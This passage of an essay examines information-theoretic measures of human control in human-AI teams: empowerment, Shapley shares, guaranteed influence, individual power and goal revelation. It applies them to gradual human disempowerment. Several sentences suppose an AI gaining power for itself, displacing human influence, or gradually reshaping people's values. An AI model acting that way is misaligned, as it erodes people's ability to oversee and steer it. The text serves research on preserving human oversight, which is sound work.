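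Empowerment estimates have a similar bias. Capacity is convex in the channel, so random errors in the estimated probabilities raise it on average, and a disconnected button will seem to have a little influence. *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction* (Trendafilov, 2017) used empowerment to measure control, alongside data from three user studies, one on tracking a car and two on finding targets together. The thesis emphasises that it takes substantial resources to build models accurate enough for such measures to be reliable.

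The actions that matter most for human control are often the rarest. If someone approves 10,000 of an AI's proposals and vetoes three, the logs contain only three observations of whether the veto works. An experimenter who sets the action to "veto" a hundred times, on proposals where a mistake would do no harm, will learn much more about whether it works than from another year of logs.

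## Whether the human share can shrink while the team's capacity grows

Suppose a person and an AI system work together for several years, and only the AI becomes more capable. The human's part of the team's influence can then shrink either by falling in bits or by staying the same in bits while becoming a smaller fraction of a larger total.

The human's fraction of the team's capacity can fall while the human's own capacity stays the same. If the human and the AI each have one switch that controls its own lamp, the team has 2 bits and the human has one of them, or 50 per cent. If the AI gets eight more switches, each with its own lamp, the team has 10 bits and the human's fraction drops to 10 per cent, although the human still has 1 bit and controls the same lamp as before.

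The human may also lose bits when both parties act on the same outcome. New calculations for the lever and the menu show that this depends on the measure.

### A stronger AI on the shared lever

In this example, the human's power stays at P_H = 1 while the AI's power rises from 1 to 15. Both make independent Gaussian pushes at full power. The table gives the human's bits under four measures, with the human's fraction of the total in brackets.

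| AI's power | Team total | AI's push unobserved | AI's push observed | Unique to the human | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.29 (37%) | 0.5 (63%) | 0 | 0.40 (50%) |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.16 (14%) | 0.5 (43%) | 0 | 0.33 (28%) |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.085 (5%) | 0.5 (32%) | 0 | 0.29 (18%) |
| 15 | 2.04 | 0.044 (2%) | 0.5 (24%) | 0 | 0.27 (13%) |

The unobserved figure, I(H;R), falls by 85 per cent because the AI's push counts as noise. The observed figure, I(H;R|A), stays at 0.5 bits because someone with a record of the AI's pushes can subtract them. The Shapley share is the average of the two here, so it falls by about a third and can't drop below 0.25 bits however strong the AI becomes.

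The human's unique information can't show a decline, because a party that isn't the stronger one never has any on this lever.

The same pattern holds if the parties can coordinate. Total joint empowerment rises from 1.16 to 2.31 bits, while the human's Shapley share falls from 0.58 bits (50 per cent) to 0.41 bits (18 per cent).

One unit of human push moves the lever by one unit in every row, but the AI moves it more and more. To get back to 0.29 unobserved bits against an AI with a power of 15, the human would need a power of 8, which means pushing almost three times as hard.

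The loss also depends on the AI ignoring the human. If the AI instead pushes at full strength in the same direction as the human, as in an earlier example, the human has 1.16 bits when the AI's power is 1 and 2.31 bits when it is 15. A more powerful AI can therefore reduce a person's influence or double it, depending on its policy.

### A longer menu

In the menu with a veto, let the number of options, n, grow from 3 to 1,023. The two act independently and make all n + 1 outcomes equally likely, so the AI picks each option equally often and the human blocks one proposal in n + 1. (Requiring independence selects one of the many optimal distributions.)

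The outcome always shows what the human did, so the real distribution is the only one to consider under the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues. The human's unique information is therefore I(H;R|A) = Ent(1/(n+1)).

The last two columns of the table give the human's Shapley share in the capacity game, each under a different assumption about what happens if the human is absent.

| Options | Team total | Unique to the human | Shapley share, absent human accepts | Shapley share, absent human blocks |
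|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.81 (41%) | 0.71 (35%) | 1.5 (75%) |
| 15 | 4 | 0.34 (8%) | 0.55 (14%) | 2.5 (63%) |
| 63 | 6 | 0.12 (2%) | 0.51 (9%) | 3.5 (58%) |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.011 (0.1%) | 0.50 (5%) | 5.5 (55%) |

The human can block everything on the longest menu, just as on the shortest, so the fall of the unique part almost to zero does not mean a near-total loss of control. The unique part falls because, under this input distribution, the human presses the button for only one proposal in 1,024, which conveys little information on average.

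If the human instead decides by tossing a fair coin, the outcome carries 1 + 0.5 log₂ n bits. Exactly 1 bit remains unique to the human as the menu grows, but the human's fraction of the total still falls from 56 to 17 per cent.

The human's share moves in opposite directions in the two Shapley columns. It falls from 0.71 to 0.50 bits if an absent human counts as accepting the AI's proposals, and rises from 1.5 to 5.5 bits if an absent human counts as blocking them. Most of the 5.5 bits and part of the 1.5 are credit for letting the AI's proposals take effect.

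In both growth tables, the human's fraction decreases under every measure that assigns the human a nonzero share. This is weak evidence of a loss, because the fraction also decreases with separate switches, where the human loses nothing.

### What the human can still guarantee

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) offers a way to compare situations without choosing one of these numbers. It studies an AI that can only give advice, and defines a person's power as what they can secure whatever the AI says.

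The definition uses utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible outcome. For each function, the person's guarantee is the highest value they can be sure of getting even with the least helpful AI. A person has at least as much power in one situation as in another if their guarantee is at least as high in the first situation for every utility function.

This comparison doesn't require a list of goals, but it leaves many pairs of situations unranked. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel, each of whom can do things the other can't. When the comparison does rank two situations, every numerical measure that respects these guarantees ranks them the same way, so such measures can conflict only over unranked pairs.

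Similarly, with the menu, the human can guarantee the value of "nothing" or of the worst option on the menu, whichever is higher. If the long menu contains every option on the short one, its worst option is at least as bad as the short menu's, so the guarantee stays the same or falls for every utility function.

A general rule follows. Suppose an AI gains new actions, and the human's actions and the effects of all existing actions stay the same.

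- The team's joint capacity can't fall, because it is a maximum over what the team can do, and the team can now do more.
- The human's guarantee can't rise for any utility function, because it is a minimum over what the AI can do.
- The human's worst-case capacity can't rise, for the same reason.

In the lever example, the worst-case capacity is the unobserved figure, which falls from 0.29 to 0.044 bits. In the menu example, it stays at 1 bit. So the human's secure influence can shrink while the team's total grows, but it doesn't have to. The Shapley share of 5.5 bits doesn't measure secure control, since it rises even when none of the human's guarantees has improved.

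One objection is that guarantees don't count the AI's help. If the AI becomes able to offer a cure for a person's illness, the person's guarantee stays the same because the AI could withhold the cure. Oberman presents this as a deliberate moral choice. It follows the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does.

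### Bits count all outcomes alike

Capacity depends on which outcomes are distinguishable, not on how much they matter, so a choice between two fonts counts as 1 bit, the same as a choice between war and peace.

Suppose the 1,023 options on the long menu are different wordings of the same email. If the wording matters, the human's unique part is 0.1 per cent of the total. If it doesn't, the only outcomes are "sent" and "not sent", so the same person and AI have 1 bit between them, and all of it belongs to the human, however many wordings the AI can produce.

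In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a measure based on goals. *Individual power*, which comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, starts with a list of goals a person might have. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, leaving aside a discount for delay. Then

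individual power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ.

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and higher values favour reliable control. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results is worth 0 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues link this measure to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. They prove a chain of bounds:

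floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to outcomes ≤ empowerment.

The middle step holds because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than the actions do. The last step holds because empowerment is the maximum directed information that any behaviour could generate.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. It assumes that all N goals are equally likely and that no two can be satisfied at once. An observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, and a result known as Fano's inequality converts this accuracy into a minimum number of bits. With an error rate of at most e, where e is no higher than the error rate of blind guessing, the floor is

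log₂ N − Ent(e) − e log₂(N−1).

None of the steps works in reverse. In the earlier example of the robot and the seven toggles, the human has more empowerment when the robot keeps the toggles working than when it keeps the goals reachable. But in the first case the human can't reach any of the goals, and goal revelation is zero. Adding toggles widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

Goal revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the one the person wants 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.53 bits. If the interface instead delivers the other goal 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails as before, an observer learns just as much about what the person wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they wanted,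 so the floor drops to zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each. The person had eight actions, and each of the five possible outcomes counted as a goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation in 58 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 42 per cent. These conditions favour agreement between the measures because every outcome was relevant and no goals were swapped.

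In a human-AI team, the human's empowerment in bits could therefore hold steady for years while shifting from things people care about to things they don't, and neither growth table would show the shift.

### The case for leaving goals out

Defenders of empowerment can reply that it doesn't require a list of human goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI assistant often doesn't know the goals of the people it affects, and that these goals vary widely. They simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to increase the user's influence, and compared the bystander's influence with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Without having to decide what the bystander wanted, they found that the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments, depending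 on the conditions.

But individual power doesn't require knowledge of anyone's actual goals either. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take possible goals from the structure of the outcomes. In the simplest list, every outcome is a goal. With this list, individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment for a single choice by a perfectly rational person. But this list also treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't answer the objection about fonts and wars.

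Other lists can give very different results. Suppose the AI on the menu proposes options at random.

- If the goals are to get each particular option or to get nothing, the human can attain "nothing" with certainty and each option with probability 1/n. With ζ = 2, individual power is log₂(1 + 1/n), which falls from 0.42 bits to 0.001 as the menu grows from 3 to 1,023 options.
- If the goals are to avoid each particular option, the human can attain any of them by blocking. Individual power is log₂ n, which rises from 1.58 bits to 10.

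A veto works well for preventing things and poorly for obtaining them, so both results are reasonable. But anyone who reports only one has in effect decided whether the human is gaining or losing power.

The list of things to avoid also shows that individual power can be high when the human has no influence. Suppose someone disconnects the human's buttons and the AI stops acting. Nothing ever happens, so the human still avoids every option, and individual power is still log₂ n. Empowerment would correctly be 0 bits. When goals overlap, as these do, a measure based on attainment can include outcomes that would have happened without the person.

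Even with goals left out, someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. In the email example, this decision changed the human share from 0.1 to 100 per cent. But it is a smaller decision than listing what people might want, and people who disagree about goals may still agree on it.

Another advantage of individual power is that it can allow for human error, whereas capacity assumes the best possible use of the actions. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu from which the person chooses directly. Suppose the person is 100 times as likely to choose the option they want as any other option. Capacity rises with every option added, but individual power with ζ = 2 is 1.5 bits for 3 options, peaks at 4.7 bits for 99, and falls to 3.0 bits for 1,023, because by then the person usually picks something they didn't want.

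### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve human interests because they depend on human work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.
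3. As AI replaces people in these roles, the dependence weakens, and people lose much of their ability to steer as well.
4. A loss in one system spreads to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, for example.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while their influence over the economy shrinks, and rapid growth can hide this loss. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs.

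This is similar to the difference between losing a fraction and losing bits, but not identical. A person can keep every bit of influence over trivial things and be unable to afford food, or lose many bits and still live comfortably.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI. Splitting joint empowerment into individual and synergistic shares could contribute to such a framework in three ways.

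Splitting joint empowerment could show when a relative loss becomes an absolute one. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI that increases human power may gain even more power for itself, and they consider it debatable whether this is a problem. It isn't one when the human and the AI have separate switches, because the AI's new lamps take nothing from the human, but it can be when both act on the same lever. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make the economy more like the shared lever. Several of the indicators they propose are fractions, such as the AI share of GDP and the proportion of popular content that humans create. The human share would fall whether the switches are separate or the lever is shared, so these indicators need an absolute measure beside them.

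Dividing joint empowerment into shares could also help researchers tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, a problem Kulveit and colleagues leave open. In the lever example, an AI with a power of 15 leaves the human with 0.044 bits if it pushes independently and 2.31 bits if it amplifies the human's push. To detect this difference, researchers would have to measure the human's capacity under the AI's actual policy, because the team's capacity alone wouldn't reveal it.

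The Shapley share may be the most useful measure here, although its dependence on a default was a weakness earlier. In a real institution, researchers can investigate what happens when people withdraw. A factory that stops when its workers strike is like a menu on which an absent human counts as blocking. If machines can run the factory alone, an absent human counts as accepting. On the menu of 1,023 options, changing the default from blocking to accepting cuts the human's Shapley share from 5.5 bits to 0.5, although the team still has 10 bits and both of the human's buttons work as before. This loss of leverage is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by weakening dependence, and it doesn't appear in the channel p(r|h,a).

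However, a division can't establish the argument itself, because it measures influence and doesn't test predictions about how companies and governments will respond to incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A division of bits doesn't test that assumption either.

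A whole society also has no single human action H and no agreed outcome R. If billions of people count as one party, their joint capacity is calculated as if they could coordinate perfectly. A dictatorship and a democracy of the same size could then have the same human share.

Finally, people can lose control over what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset goals as well as achieve them. If an AI system gradually changes people's values, they may keep all their influence over outcomes but use it for goals the AI has shaped. Empowerment doesn't measure this loss because it ignores goals, and individual power doesn't measure it if the list of goals stays fixed. Oberman also leaves changes in what people want to future work.

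### Figures that belong together

Since any one figure can mislead, a report on a human-AI team should state which outcomes it distinguishes and then give at least the following:

- the team's capacity
- the human's capacity under the AI's current policy and in the worst case, both in bits and as a fraction of the total
- the human's chances of attaining or preventing the outcomes that matter most
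- what happens if the human does nothing

The table below shows what these figures might be for the menu when the AI proposes options at random. The last row is an invented example of a change in default.

| Figure | 3 options | 1,023 options |
|---|---|---|
| Team's capacity | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| Human's capacity under the current policy | 1 bit (50%) | 1 bit (10%) |
| Human's capacity in the worst case | 1 bit (50%) | 1 bit (10%) |
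| Chance of preventing an unwanted option | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of obtaining a wanted option | 33% | 0.1% |
| If the human doesn't respond | The AI waits | The AI goes ahead |

The human has the same number of bits in both columns. The other rows show that the human can still stop anything, but has little chance of getting a particular option and now has to pay attention to every proposal.

The report could also include the unique, redundant and synergistic parts, as long as it specifies the measure and the input distribution. These parts alone would be a poor guide to either growth case, because a party can have influence with little or no unique information.

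For a system in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to monitor goal revelation from logs. Let p be the rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q the average fraction of the listed goals that an outcome satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. If all goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q)).

For example, suppose there are four goals and each outcome satisfies exactly one, so q is 25 per cent. If people succeed 90 per cent of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. If they succeed 50 per cent of the time, the minimum drops to 0.21 bits. But if they never succeed, the minimum is 0.42 bits, because consistent failure also reveals something about what they wanted. The success rate therefore has to be reported alongside the bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI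 system to increase goal revelation, because rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts that measurement.
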